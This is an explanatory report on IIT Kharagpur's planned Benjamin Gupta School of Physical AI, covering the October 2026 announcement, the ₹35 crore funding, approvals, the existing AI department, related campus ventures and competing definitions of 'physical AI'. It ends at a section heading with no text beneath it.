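# IIT-Kharagpur's planned Benjamin Gupta School of Physical AI

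## What IIT-Kharagpur announced in October 2026

The Benjamin Gupta School of Physical AI is a planned school at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur (IIT Kharagpur), a public engineering and science university in West Bengal. The institute announced the plan on Monday 26 October 2026 and put its cost at ₹35 crore (350 million rupees, or about $3.8 million). "Physical AI" roughly means artificial intelligence that senses, models or acts on the physical world, unlike a chatbot, which handles only text and images.

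The institute has signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) for the school with Vinod Gupta, a philanthropist and former student, and the IITKGP Foundation USA, which channels gifts to the institute. An MoU states what the signatories intend to do and usually binds them less than a contract would. How firmly this one binds them depends on its wording, which does not seem to be public.

The Indian Institutes of Technology are 23 public institutes that receive money from India's central government, design their own courses and grant their own degrees. Kharagpur is the oldest. It opened in 1951 and was celebrating its 75th anniversary when it announced the school. Parliament declared it an "institution of national importance" in the *Indian Institute of Technology (Kharagpur) Act, 1956*, which applied only to Kharagpur. The *Institutes of Technology Act, 1961* put Kharagpur and the younger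 institutes under common rules, and later amendments have added more institutes.

Nearly everything public about the new school comes from one Press Trust of India (PTI) report, which summarised the institute's statement on the day of the announcement. Business Standard's *IIT-Kharagpur to set up India's first dedicated school of Physical AI* (2026), Rediff's *IIT-Kharagpur Establishes India's First Physical AI School* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *IIT Kharagpur To Establish India's First Physical AI School* (2026) carried the summary in almost the same words. The Bengali daily Bartaman Patrika ran the news a few days later in *দেশের প্রথম ফিজিক্যাল এআই স্কুল গড়ছে খড়্গপুর আইআইটি* (2026), again with "the country's first" in the headline. All these headlines repeat a single claim by the institute, so they are not independent evidence for it. The claim is open to dispute because IIT BHU,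 in Varanasi, has a web page for a school of the same kind, *School of Physical AI*.

### The money

Vinod Gupta's family is to give ₹12.5 crore and an anonymous alumnus ₹10 crore, with the public institute paying the rest. PTI gave no figure for the institute's share, but subtracting the two gifts from the ₹35 crore total leaves ₹12.5 crore. Private donors would cover a little under two thirds of the cost. The institute has not said whether its share is new money or includes existing expenses, such as current staff salaries.

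IIT-Kharagpur has also not said when the money will arrive or over how many years it will spend it. That makes the total hard to judge, because ₹35 crore spread over ten years would be a much smaller annual budget than ₹35 crore spent in one. In March 2026 the institute gave more detail about another new school, for digital learning, applied AI and machine learning. *IIT Kharagpur launches of school of digital learning, applied AI, machine learning* (Careers360, 2026) reported an initial commitment of $1 million on signature of the agreement.

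The school's total budget of $3.8 million is modest by Kharagpur's standards. According to Careers360, the institute secured 336 sponsored research projects worth nearly ₹359 crore in 2025–26, about ten times the school's budget. In November 2026, Google committed $5 million to AI research, training and infrastructure on the campus. The Pioneer's *Google commits $5 million to IIT Kharagpur for AI research* (2026) put that at about ₹46 crore, and the $3.8 million figure for the school uses the same exchange rate. The Pioneer did not connect Google's money with the school.

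### What the school is meant to do

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which programmers collect examples of a task and let a training procedure find a function that fits them, instead of writing out the rules themselves. The function is usually a neural network, which has a great many adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by some of these numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. For example, to estimate the temperature inside a furnace from sensors on its outer wall, engineers gather thousands of past sensor readings for which they also know the inside temperature. The network starts with random numbers, so its first estimates are useless. The training procedure measures the error, shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this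 until the estimates stop improving. Even an accurate network can worry engineers, because nothing in the procedure stops it from producing an answer that violates conservation of energy, and nobody can tell from the numbers why it produced the answer it did. People call such a model a black box.

The institute's director, Suman Chakraborty, used the same phrase, saying that the school would try to move beyond treating AI as a black box and would encourage professionals to combine algorithms with the science of their own field. Chakraborty said the next great leap for AI will change "the way we understand, engineer and interact with the physical world". The institute also said that it wants to develop AI that is reliable, explainable and responsible, above all for safety-critical uses, where a failure can injure people or cause serious damage. This aim rests on the idea that a model with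 scientific knowledge built into it is more trustworthy than one trained on data alone. PTI's report of the announcement cites no experiments testing that idea.

The institute listed seven areas of work. PTI introduced them with "such as", so the list may grow:

- physics-informed machine learning, which trains a model to fit known physical laws as well as data;
- scientific AI, the use of AI to make or test scientific findings;
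- digital twins, computer models of one particular object (a turbine, say) that measurements from the object keep up to date;
- intelligent robotics;
- autonomous systems, machines that choose their own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction;
- advanced sensing;
- AI-enabled experimentation, in which AI helps to plan or run laboratory work.

Only two of the seven are about machines that move or act by themselves. The others are about calculation, measurement and the laboratory, a wider range than companies usually mean by physical AI.

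The school will house the institute's Department of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in August 2024, and will support research across departments. Its programmes are for students, researchers and working professionals. The institute wants people from medicine and the life sciences to take part alongside engineers and physical scientists. It also mentioned partnerships with companies, startups, hospitals, research laboratories and institutions abroad. PTI named no company, hospital or laboratory, and it is unclear whether any has agreed to take part.

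### Approvals and the opening date

Business Standard reported that academic programmes should begin "in the upcoming session, subject to necessary approvals". PTI did not say whose approvals were needed, but the main ones follow from the 1961 Act.

A new degree at an IIT has to satisfy both the Board of Governors and the Senate. The Board runs the institute. It decides policy, creates academic posts and sets up courses of study. The Senate, chaired by the director and made up mainly of the institute's professors, controls the standards of teaching and examination. It also makes the Ordinances, which set out who may enter a degree course and what the course contains, but the Board can change or cancel any of them.

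The school itself is a less clear case. Under the Act, an institute's Statutes cover the formation of "departments of teaching", and a new or amended Statute takes effect only after the Visitor, who for every IIT is the President of India, assents to it. But the Act does not list schools separately among the matters for Statutes, and the one department that the school is certain to contain already exists, so Kharagpur may well not need a new Statute.

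Other IITs bring proposals for new units to their own governing bodies. IIT Palakkad's *Minutes of the 26th Meeting of Board of Governors* (2026) record an April 2026 request for the Board to approve a new department of materials and metallurgical engineering. IIT Jodhpur's *Minutes of 44th Senate Meeting* (2026) show that five new departments and fourteen new degree programmes came before the Senate at its March meeting, after consultations with national advisory committees and people from industry.

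Board papers from IIT Kharagpur (2026) give some idea of how long the institute takes to approve a new degree. Its centre for Indian knowledge systems had proposed a master's programme. A postgraduate committee accepted it in principle, but wanted the centre to submit the new courses, look into job prospects for graduates and consult on the number of seats. On 17 December 2025 the Senate approved, again in principle, a two-year Master of Science with 15 seats, and sent it to the Board for ratification. Students would enter through GATE, a national examination for postgraduate admissions, starting in the academic year 2026–27. Other proposals in the same papers date from March 2026, so the Board took up the degree at least ten weeks after the Senate approved it.

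Even the director's proposal to rename a technology centre went to the Senate and then the Board. The papers also list the setting up of another named school, the Jyoti Chatterjee School of Digital Engineering, as an item for the Board. The Benjamin Gupta School probably has to go through this step too.

"The upcoming session" could mean the spring semester, which begins around January 2027, or the 2027–28 academic year, which begins around July. A January start would give the institute about ten weeks after the announcement to get the programmes approved by its committees, Senate and Board and then admit students. July is much more likely for full degrees. The knowledge-systems degree's first academic year began about seven months after the Senate's vote. Undergraduate admissions also follow a national calendar. In 2026, the institute matched its schedule for a new sports-based entry route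 to the national allocation of IIT seats, with three rounds of offers from 21 June to 5 July. A short course for working professionals does not depend on that calendar and could start sooner.

The institute still has much to settle about the Physical AI school. The knowledge-systems degree had a title, a length, a number of seats and an entrance examination by the time the Senate voted on it. PTI reported none of these for the school, and did not say whether its first programmes would be bachelor's degrees, master's degrees or certificates. The institute's full statement may have contained more than PTI's short summary, but it does not seem to be online.

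The report names no head for the school and mentions no new teaching posts. Kharagpur has been hiring heavily. Chakraborty said in a statement reported by Careers360 that selection committees had chosen 249 faculty members between October 2025 and mid-June 2026, 151 of them new recruits. The rest were presumably promotions. It is unknown how many of the 249 work on AI or would join the school. The school has no announced building. *IIT Kharagpur unveils Rs 1,000 crore campus transformation* (Sakshi Gupta, 2026) describes a construction programme under way on the campus, which includes five hostels for 4,500 students and more academic space, but PTI's report does not connect the school with it.

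As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Senate or the Board had approved the school, that the institute had appointed anyone to lead it, or that students could apply.

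## The department, the donors and the money

The school will take in the institute's Department of Artificial Intelligence, which already admits undergraduates, trains researchers and works on climate models and safe control. The school would add a name, ₹35 crore and a wider remit. Their effect will depend partly on what Kharagpur means by a school and partly on whether it spends the money or invests it.

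### What a school is at Kharagpur

IIT Kharagpur has no obvious rule for what counts as a school. In November 2026, its list of academic units had separate headings for schools, departments, centres, centres of excellence and academies, with no definitions. Some units' names also didn't match their headings. The G.S. Sanyal School of Telecommunication was listed under departments, and two of the nine entries under schools had "centre" in their names.

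In practice, a department covers a discipline, such as physics or civil engineering, and usually teaches it from bachelor's level up. A centre tends to focus on a research topic and may offer no degree, although the Senate has backed a master's degree at the centre for Indian knowledge systems. Schools mostly teach professional subjects that cut across engineering. Six of the nine schools are named after people, often donors, and these six cover management, intellectual property law, leadership, entrepreneurship, infrastructure and quality control. None of those subjects was among the 24 undergraduate courses in the 2026 edition of Careers360's *IIT Kharagpur Seat Matrix*, which copies the official table of places.

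The Vinod Gupta School of Management shows how a donor-named school can develop. According to the school, it opened in 1993 after Gupta gave $2 million. It was the first management school at any IIT. It now runs an MBA, an executive MBA in Kolkata and a doctoral programme. It also offers a financial engineering degree jointly with two of the institute's departments, and a diploma in business analytics with two other institutions. In 2022 it had 28 faculty members and 392 students. Two million dollars could not have paid that many staff for three decades, so most of the running costs must have come from elsewhere, presumably the institute's budget and student fees.

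The Benjamin Gupta School will contain a department, which none of the existing named schools does on the institute's list. The closest match at Kharagpur is a larger type of unit called a faculty. The Faculty of Integrated Health Sciences and Technology, for example, groups the Department of Medical Science and Technology with a centre for affordable healthcare and a medical research centre. IIT Kanpur has planned a similar structure for its own donor-funded school, with a Department of Intelligent Systems and five research centres.

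PTI named nothing else the school would contain. It is also unclear whether the department's head would answer to a dean of the school, as the management school's staff do to theirs, or whether the department's degrees would change. The new school was not on the institute's list in November, but that is weak evidence about its progress, because the Jyoti Chatterjee School, which the institute announced in March, was missing too.

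### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

The department began as a centre. In August 2017 the then director, Partha Pratim Chakrabarti, said that a centre of excellence in AI would need ₹20 crore to start its core infrastructure, Firstpost reported. The first funding was ₹5.64 crore from Capillary Technologies, a customer-engagement software company that started in the institute's business incubator. The money was for computers, hardware simulation platforms, software and course design, according to India Education Diary's *IIT Kharagpur to boost Artificial Intelligence education supported by Capillary Technologies*. The computer science department led the project, together with two electrical and electronics departments.

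The centre opened in April 2018 to do research, apply AI to problems in industry, run teaching and outreach, and help start companies. It became a department in 2024, after the institute introduced bachelor's and master's degrees in AI, according to IIT Kharagpur's site for the department. Virendra Tewari, then the institute's director, inaugurated the department on 29 August, according to IIT Kharagpur's *Past Events*. The new school will take in this department, which is little more than two years old.

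IIT Kharagpur describes five ways to study in the department:

- a four-year Bachelor of Technology (BTech) covering theory, software, systems and applications;
- a Master of Technology (MTech) with four core theory courses, three core laboratory courses and a year-long research project;
- a dual degree, which students from other departments can join by the end of their sixth semester if their marks are good enough and there are seats;
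- a PhD, which takes working professionals and sponsored candidates as well as full-time students on institute stipends;
- a "micro-specialisation" of one foundation course and two electives.

The department has more than 40 PhD students, some with scholarships from the government or from companies, including Google, Microsoft and Tata Consultancy Services. The BTech had 50 places in both 2025 and 2026, compared with 140 in computer science. The degree appears in the official first-round admissions list for 2024, which CollegeDekho (2024) reproduced, so its first students should graduate in 2028. With four full year groups of 50, the department would have about 200 undergraduates.

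Four research groups, each led by one professor, form the core of the department's research, and two of them already work on problems that fit the new school.

Adway Mitra's group uses machine learning to study the climate. In the long term, it aims to build a model of the world, with a special focus on India, that can simulate how global climate change would affect regional weather, farming, settlements and health. This work fits the institute's broad sense of physical AI, although it involves no moving machines.

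Prabhat Kumar Mishra's group combines AI with control theory, the mathematics of steering a machine or process by measuring what it does and correcting it. The group is mainly interested in planning and decisions, but also considers sensors, motors and the communication links between them. It cites safety guarantees and explainability as reasons for the work, and both are also among the school's stated aims. Mishra spoke in 2024 on the safe interaction of an agent with its environment and in 2025 on model predictive control.

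Model predictive control illustrates what a safety guarantee means here. The controller contains a mathematical model of what it controls, such as a furnace. At each step, it calculates how the furnace would respond over the next few minutes to various sequences of commands. It rejects any sequence that would take the temperature past a fixed limit and picks the one that best meets its objective from those that remain. It then carries out only the first command, measures the furnace again and repeats the calculation. The temperature stays within the limit as long as the model is accurate and the calculation always finds a permissible sequence. The guarantee may fail if the model is wrong, which is a serious problem when the model is a neural network trained on limited data.

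The other two groups' work is less closely related to physical AI. Mahesh Mohan's group works on signal processing and computer vision, with uses in farming, health and finance. The group led by Plaban Kumar Bhowmick, who also heads the department, studies graph data, which records things and the links between them. Its work includes predicting where other molecules will bind to a protein, and "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

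The department lists robotics and cyber-physical systems among its project areas, along with agriculture, law and healthcare. But none of the four groups works mainly on robots, digital twins or automated laboratories, which are central to what the school has promised. The school will therefore need new staff or a lot of help from departments such as mechanical engineering. The institute has not said which departments will take part.

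### How hard it is to get in

The Joint Seat Allocation Authority (JoSAA) fills the undergraduate places at all the IITs. Candidates sit a national exam, JEE Advanced, and list the courses they want in order of preference. JoSAA then works down the ranking and gives each candidate the highest choice still available. The closing rank of a course is the rank of the last person admitted, so a lower number means stiffer competition.

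JoSAA does this in several rounds. Between rounds, some candidates withdraw or move to a course they prefer. Their places pass to people further down the ranking, so the closing rank usually rises. For open, gender-neutral places on Kharagpur's AI course, the closing rank was 839 after the second round and 852 after the third (JoSAA, 2025). The final figure was 953. Only 16 of the 50 places are in this category. Most of the others are for women, or for candidates from disadvantaged castes, tribes and poorer families, who have separate rankings.

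Press reports mix up the rounds. Shukla (2026), in *JoSAA Counselling 2026*, gave the 2025 closing rank as 839 in the text and 953 in a table. The table set 953 beside 1,026 for 2026, but the 2026 figure came from the third round, with more rounds to follow. The third-round closing rank went from 852 in 2025 to 1,026 in 2026, so the course became somewhat easier to enter. The same seems to have happened at IIT Hyderabad and IIT Gandhinagar, where the closing ranks for AI after three rounds in 2026 were already higher than the 2025 figures in the same table. Candidates may have become less interested in AI degrees, or there may have been more places on similar courses, but we can't tell which from these ranks.

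Computer science is still the first choice of the strongest applicants to Kharagpur. In 2025, admission to it closed at rank 466, according to IIT Kharagpur's *How Hard Is It to Get into IIT KGP's AI Programs?*, a promotional page from the institute's online teaching arm. The best-ranked student in an open AI place that year was ranked 461, so almost nobody who could have taken computer science chose AI instead. The gap is smaller for the MTech, where general-category admission closed at a GATE score of 764 for AI and 781 for computer science.

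### Vinod Gupta's gifts and his advice

Vinod Gupta graduated from Kharagpur in agricultural engineering in 1967, then took two master's degrees at the University of Nebraska. In an early job at a mobile-home manufacturer, he had to research rival companies and found that the information was hard to get and soon out of date. In 1972 he set up a business to sell better lists. It became infoUSA and later infoGROUP, which supplied marketing databases and was sold for $680 million in 2010.

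The new school's name commemorates Gupta's late son, Benjamin. It is at least the third school at Kharagpur to which Gupta has given money, after the management school and the Rajiv Gandhi School of Intellectual Property Law. CollegeDekho reported a separate $1 million donation for the law school, but *Call to expand AI research by IIT* (Chowdhury, 2019) reported that a single $2 million grant had helped set up both the law and management schools. In March 2019 Gupta gave another $1 million for a professorship in thermodynamics, in memory of a former teacher, A.S. Davis. These earlier gifts total $3 million or $4 million, depending on which account of the law school is right.

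The family's ₹12.5 crore for the AI school is worth about $1.4 million at the November 2026 exchange rate. That is less than Gupta gave for the management school in 1993, even before adjusting for inflation.

The Benjamin Gupta School's whole budget, about $3.8 million, is far less than Gupta once thought an AI centre would need. In an interview with Chowdhury in Calcutta on 24 March 2019, Gupta said the institute should do much more in AI and build a world-class research centre. Gupta suggested raising $25 million to $50 million for it, and later in the interview $50 million to $100 million, pointing out that some foreign universities were investing as much as $500 million. The school's budget is about 15% of the lowest of these figures.

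Gupta also suggested Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and another Kharagpur graduate, as a donor. Gupta said the institute should offer to name the centre after Pichai, and was sure that Pichai would agree. The institute's dean of alumni affairs, Subrata Chattopadhyay, told Chowdhury only that "we will look into it".

Pichai announced Google's $5 million more than seven years later, on 21 November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Google announces $5 million funding for IIT Kharagpur to boost AI research*, 2026). There is no public evidence that Gupta's advice led to the funding, and he had suggested raising at least five times as much. The money is for work on Indian languages, agriculture, materials science and educational technology, according to Kapoor's *Google's $5 million support for IIT Kharagpur to take country's AI-for-all vision* (2026). Materials science fits the new school's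 interest in scientific AI, and some farming projects might involve sensors or robots, but language and educational technology have little to do with the school.

### The institute's other AI ventures

Kharagpur announced a lot of AI projects in 2026, and several cover some of the same ground as the Benjamin Gupta School.

The Benjamin Gupta School probably overlaps most with the Jyoti Chatterjee School of Digital Engineering, Applied Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, whose donor, a 1977 graduate, has pledged up to $5 million over five years. Careers360 reported that everything after the first $1 million comes as annual "gap funding", which presumably means that the donor covers what the school cannot raise elsewhere. If Chatterjee pays the full $5 million, that school will have about ₹46 crore, more than the Benjamin Gupta School.

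The Chatterjee School comes under the dean of research and development, and the institute presented it as a move away from "traditional degree-oriented structures". It is meant to have laboratories hosted by companies and places to test AI systems, and to turn prototypes into products. The Benjamin Gupta School, by contrast, contains a teaching department and plans academic programmes. A simple division of labour would leave degrees to the Benjamin Gupta School and industrial development to the Chatterjee School.

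The plans for the Benjamin Gupta School include developing technology with companies, startups and hospitals. The Chatterjee School also intends to work on physical applications, in healthcare, manufacturing, infrastructure and energy, and has a hospital for trying out its medical systems, the Dr Shyama Prasad Mookerjee Super Speciality Hospital. Neither announcement explained how the two schools would share this work.

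Kharagpur also has an older body in nearly the same field, the AI4ICPS I Hub Foundation. It set up the foundation in 2020 as a separate legal entity to turn university AI research into products that industry can use on a large scale (The Week, 2020). The foundation belongs to a national programme on cyber-physical systems, according to KGP Chronicle's *AI4ICPS Setting Pace for India's Transition to Smart Industry Hub*. In these systems, computers read sensors and control physical equipment, such as a factory line or a power grid. Adding machine learning to them gives something very close to what the institute now calls physical AI. PTI's report on the Benjamin Gupta School does not mention the hub, although it would be an obvious partner.

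A third related unit, the Vikram Sodhi Centre of Excellence for AI-enabled Geological and Mining Systems, has a narrower subject. The institute set it up in April 2026 with ₹15 crore over five years from a mining investor, as Business Today (2026) reported. The centre aims to build AI systems suited to India's geology, which could easily involve digital twins of mines, advanced sensing and models that combine data with the physics of rock. All of these fit the Benjamin Gupta School's list of subjects, but the centre is separate and has its own funding.

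In teaching, the overlap is mostly in short courses. In August, the institute opened a Texas AI Learning Centre in Houston to teach AI, build skills and work on industry's problems, according to Free Press Journal's *IIT Kharagpur's Houston AI Centre Aims To Build Global Platform For Skills* (2026). The institute's online arm offers graduates of any subject an executive certificate in building AI products, with no entrance test. The Benjamin Gupta School could distinguish its professional courses by teaching the science and engineering that general AI courses leave out, and by giving people time with real machines, which online courses cannot offer.

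Naya India (2026), a Hindi news outlet, reported in November that the institute also plans a four-year AI degree for students who went to school in Bengali. The AI department would be the natural place to teach it, and has already featured a course on machine learning in Bengali. If the department takes on the degree, its staff will have to teach more undergraduates while helping to set up the new school. A shortage of teachers could then hold the school back more than a lack of money.

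### What ₹35 crore buys

PTI called the ₹35 crore an "investment" but did not say, in the copy of its report carried by Business Standard, whether the institute will spend the money directly or put it into an endowment and spend only the income. Spending it directly would make the annual budget about three times as large, at least for a while.

If the institute spends the ₹35 crore evenly over five years, it will have ₹7 crore a year. If it instead invests the full amount at an assumed 6.5% a year and spends only the returns, it will have about ₹2.3 crore a year (0.065 × 35) and keep the original sum.

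The fund stays intact only in nominal terms, though, because prices rise. With inflation at 4%, also an assumption, the institute would have to put ₹1.4 crore of the first year's income back into the fund to preserve its purchasing power, leaving less than ₹0.9 crore to spend. An endowment of this size could support a few people or scholarships for a very long time, but it could not cover the cost of running a school.

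There are options in between. The institute could invest the money and spend both the income and the original sum over ten years, which would give about ₹4.9 crore a year at a 6.5% return. Or it could endow the donors' ₹22.5 crore and spend its own ₹12.5 crore over five years. The school would then have about ₹4 crore a year for the first five years and about ₹1.5 crore a year after that.

Nobody outside the institute can work out what the plan would cost without a list of posts and equipment. Kharagpur's earlier gifts and projects give some idea of what such sums have paid for. The table converts dollars at the November 2026 rate and does not adjust for inflation, so the older items would cost more today.

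| What the money was for | Amount | How many times ₹35 crore would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Endowing a salary supplement for one professor (2019) | $1 million, about ₹9.2 crore | 3.8 |
| Capillary's seed money for the AI centre | ₹5.64 crore | 6.2 |
| Core infrastructure for the AI centre (2017 estimate) | ₹20 crore | 1.75 |
| The AI centre for mining, over five years (2026) | ₹15 crore | 2.3 |
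| The Jyoti Chatterjee School, over five years, at most (2026) | $5 million, about ₹46 crore | 0.8 |

Gupta's $1 million professorship supplements the normal salary of a senior professor in mechanical engineering and did not create a new post. If the institute put the whole ₹35 crore into an endowment, it could fund fewer than four such supplements and would have nothing left for laboratories or students.

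Equipment looks more affordable. If the school spends ₹7 crore a year, that is more each year than Capillary gave to start the AI centre. It should be enough to equip some good teaching and research laboratories, though robots need technicians and spare parts, and computers for training neural networks go out of date within a few years. The money would not pay for the world-class centre that Gupta described in 2019.

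Professors are harder to fund this way, because they expect to stay for decades and a five-year budget runs out. The institute would have to put new permanent posts on its ordinary payroll, as it presumably did at the management school. Its ₹12.5 crore share could help pay for them. But if that share consists of salaries it already pays in the AI department, the only new money is the donors' ₹22.5 crore. That comes to ₹4.5 crore a year for five years, or about ₹1.5 crore a year as an endowment.

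## What "physical AI" means

What the school can do with ₹35 crore also depends on how it defines physical AI, since a robotics laboratory usually costs more to run than a group that writes simulations.

According to PTI's summary in Business Standard, IIT Kharagpur defined physical AI in a statement as the development of "intelligent systems that can understand and interact with the physical world". The institute said these systems incorporate "scientific principles, real-world sensing and intelligent control", whereas conventional AI relies mainly on data, algorithms and digital applications.

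The contrast is loose, because all seven areas on the institute's list also run on data and algorithms. The definition is ambiguous too. On a strict reading, a system has to combine scientific principles, sensing and control, and has to interact with the world as well as understand it. A neural network that calculates the pressure in an artery does not interact with the world, yet it belongs to physics-informed machine learning, the first area on the list. So the institute either thinks that some of these elements are enough, or counts useful tools as part of the subject along with finished systems.

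### Where the phrase came from

The term "physical AI" began in robotics. In *Skills for physical artificial intelligence*, Miriyev and Kovac (2020) argued that robotics researchers needed to be taught a new combination of skills. Their paper was the first to define the term, according to Brogan's Imperial College London news article, *Skills development in Physical AI could cultivate lifelike intelligent robots*. Empa, the Swiss materials laboratory where both men worked, defines it in *Physical AI (PAI)* as the theory and practice of creating physical systems that can do tasks people usually associate with intelligent organisms.

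Kovac complained that work on robot "bodies" had fallen far behind work on robot "brains". The two researchers wanted engineers to develop a robot's shape, materials, sensors, moving parts and learning system together, instead of building a body and then programming it. A soft gripper, for example, needs less precise control than a steel claw to hold a tomato, because its material moulds to the tomato's shape. They named five essential disciplines: materials science, mechanical engineering, computer science, biology and chemistry. Kharagpur's list has much less about bodies and materials.

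A broader meaning appeared soon after the narrow one. *Physical Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2021) keeps robots as one type, with all the parts in a single machine, and adds a "distributed" type, with parts spread across a building, a farm or a city. Its examples include cameras and humidity sensors that help predict the best time to harvest, and body sensors that warn a care centre when an elderly person may be about to fall. In both cases, people still do the physical work.

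Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, then made the phrase famous. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Taipei that "the next wave of AI is physical AI", according to Caulfield's post on the company's blog, *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*. Huang described it as AI that understands the laws of physics and can work among people. In a more practical definition quoted by Quartz, the company described physical AI as models that can follow instructions and carry out complex tasks in the real world by themselves.

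Nvidia's usage has shifted a little since. In March 2026, Nvidia's *What is Physical AI?* listed cameras alongside robots and self-driving cars, and had a section on "smart spaces", such as warehouses where fixed cameras track people and vehicles. By November, the opening definition in Nvidia's *What Is Physical AI?* mentioned only factory robots and robotaxis, although cameras still appeared further down under industrial AI. The company divides the work into training a model, testing it in simulation and running it on the machine. It sells computers for all three stages, which gives it a commercial reason to treat them as one field.

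Huang's "laws of physics" also differ from Kharagpur's "scientific principles". By the phrase, Nvidia mostly means a practical grasp of space, motion and collisions, learned from sensor data and simulation. A robot trained this way may learn that an unsupported cup falls, without containing any equation for gravity. The Kharagpur director's call to combine algorithms with science suggests building such equations into the model.

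*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and proposes one. Under this definition, a physical AI system must perceive its surroundings, keep some representation of how its actions would affect them, act through physical equipment, and use the results to correct itself. Engineers call this a closed loop. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in a survey also titled *Physical AI* and led from the National University of Singapore, focused more narrowly on robots that learn how to represent the world or make decisions. They included older planning and control methods only where these support such robots.

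*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) uses "physical AI" to mean both AI with a physical form and AI that becomes more capable by exploring and experimenting in the world, which may also add to human knowledge. The second meaning is close to what Kharagpur calls AI-enabled experimentation.

The Indian government's definition is closer to Nvidia's. *Physical AI* (Yadav, Singh and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, describes the subject as the union of AI with machines that sense, reason and act. The school at IIT BHU also focuses on intelligent machines, autonomous systems and robotics. Kharagpur's definition is unusually broad by comparison.

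### Neighbouring fields

Robotics is older than physical AI and includes machines that don't learn. The first industrial robot, a hydraulic arm called Unimate, started lifting hot metal castings at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. It repeated a fixed motion. IBM's *What is physical AI?* contrasts physical AI with robots built before AI, which generally followed rules or scripts and could do only narrow tasks in places that engineers had arranged for them.

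Embodied AI is the field closest to physical AI. Its researchers study how an agent's body shapes what it can sense and do. The body can be virtual, and many experiments put a simulated robot in a simulated house. The Shanghai laboratory's *Physical AI* leaves out agents that exist only in simulation but includes some systems that have no body in the usual sense. A network of traffic lights would qualify if it measured queues, changed its timings and adjusted them again based on the result. A real example of AI acting on the physical world without a robot comes from 2022, when Degrave and colleagues used a neural network, trained by trial and error, to control the magnets of the TCV tokamak. The magnets' fields hold extremely hot gas in place inside the machine.

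Kharagpur's AI4ICPS hub works on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control equipment such as a car's anti-lock brakes. Designers must consider timing, because a correct calculation is useless if it arrives too late to act on. Many of these systems work well with fixed rules. The Shanghai monograph treats physical AI as an extra layer in some of them that lets them interpret new conditions, predict what an action would do and adapt.

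Physics-informed machine learning is a method that engineers can use to build the model inside a robot's controller, or to study a fluid on a desktop computer with no equipment attached. It belongs to physical AI in the Shanghai sense only when it is part of a larger system that acts.

### Acting on the world and modelling it

The seven areas on Kharagpur's list fall roughly into two groups. Intelligent robotics and autonomous systems act on the world, while physics-informed machine learning, scientific AI and digital twins mainly model it. Advanced sensing supports both groups, and AI-enabled experimentation can combine them if the AI both predicts a result and runs the test.

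The mathematics of the two strands differs. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction*, start from the state of the world at time *t*, written *s*ₜ, which might be the temperature throughout a furnace. The AI sees only part of this state, through its sensors. It may also take an action, *a*ₜ, such as changing the gas supply. The history *h*ₜ contains everything the AI has observed so far and every action it has taken. In slightly simplified form, a world model is the probability

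*p*(*s*ₜ₊₁, …, *s*ₜ₊ₕ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

This gives the likely states over the next *h* steps if the operator takes a particular series of actions. A system that acts needs a policy instead:

*π*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *l*)

The policy gives the probability of choosing each action now, given the history and an instruction *l*, such as "hold the furnace at 900°C". The model predicts how hot the furnace would get with more gas, while the policy sets the gas flow. A weather model includes no actions, because forecasters can't change the weather.

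The usual tests for the two also differ. Xiang and colleagues list prediction error among those for a world model, and success and safety among those for a system that acts. Doing well on one set of tests doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. For example, a furnace model might be accurate on average but wrong near the temperature at which the lining cracks, and a controller that relied on it could heat the furnace to that temperature.

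Mistakes in action are also harder to undo. A bad weather forecast doesn't change the weather, and someone can check it before relying on it. A robot that spills a chemical has changed its surroundings and must take the spill into account in its next decision. Researchers can't restart a laboratory experiment from a saved point, as they can with a simulation.

Model predictive control combines the strands because the controller uses a model to choose each action. One of the AI department's groups already studies it.

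### Seven test cases

The table applies five definitions to seven cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences, because the sources for the definitions discuss only some of the cases.

| Case | Miriyev and Kovac | NVIDIA, November 2026 | Shanghai's *Physical AI* | Xiang and colleagues | IIT Kharagpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm that adjusts its grip | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
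| Driverless car | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple thermostat | No | No | Barely | Yes, by the formula | Unclear |
| Weather model | No | No | Only as a component | Borderline | Probably, by its list |
| Blood-flow model with no robot | No | No | Only as a component | Borderline | Yes, by its list |
| Chatbot that reads a sensor | No | No | No | Perhaps, as perception | Unclear |
| Laboratory robot that picks its next experiment | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

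Every definition except the oldest clearly covers the arm, the car and the laboratory robot. The oldest, from Miriyev and Kovac, describes lifelike machines whose bodies and brains are developed together, and an ordinary steel arm with a smart camera does not clearly fit it.

The thermostat is an awkward case because it has a complete closed loop. It measures the temperature, turns on the heating below 19°C, turns it off above 21°C and responds to the result. But it has no representation of what its actions will do. A heating controller that learned how fast a house warms up, checked the forecast and started early on cold mornings would have one. The Shanghai monograph describes a range from fixed regulators to systems that cope with changing tasks, with no sharp boundary between them. The policy formula from Xiang and colleagues would include even the simple thermostat, since it too picks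 an action from what it has observed, though they presumably did not intend that.

Kharagpur differs from most of the others on whether the blood-flow model counts as physical AI. Suppose a network estimates the pressure in a narrowed artery from a scan, and a surgeon uses the estimate to decide whether to operate. Only the surgeon acts here, and if informing that decision were enough to make the network physical AI, almost any medical software would qualify. But if engineers put the same network, unchanged, into a robot that steers a catheter, it would become part of a physical AI system by anyone's definition. It is unclear whether Xiang and colleagues would count the blood-flow model, because they include simulation under physical constraints but leave the wider use of deep learning in physics research to surveys of AI for science.

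A chatbot that reads a thermometer and reports the temperature is doing digital work with one unusual input. It would start to look like physical AI if it could control the heating and correct its own mistakes.

### Is it a new name for old fields?

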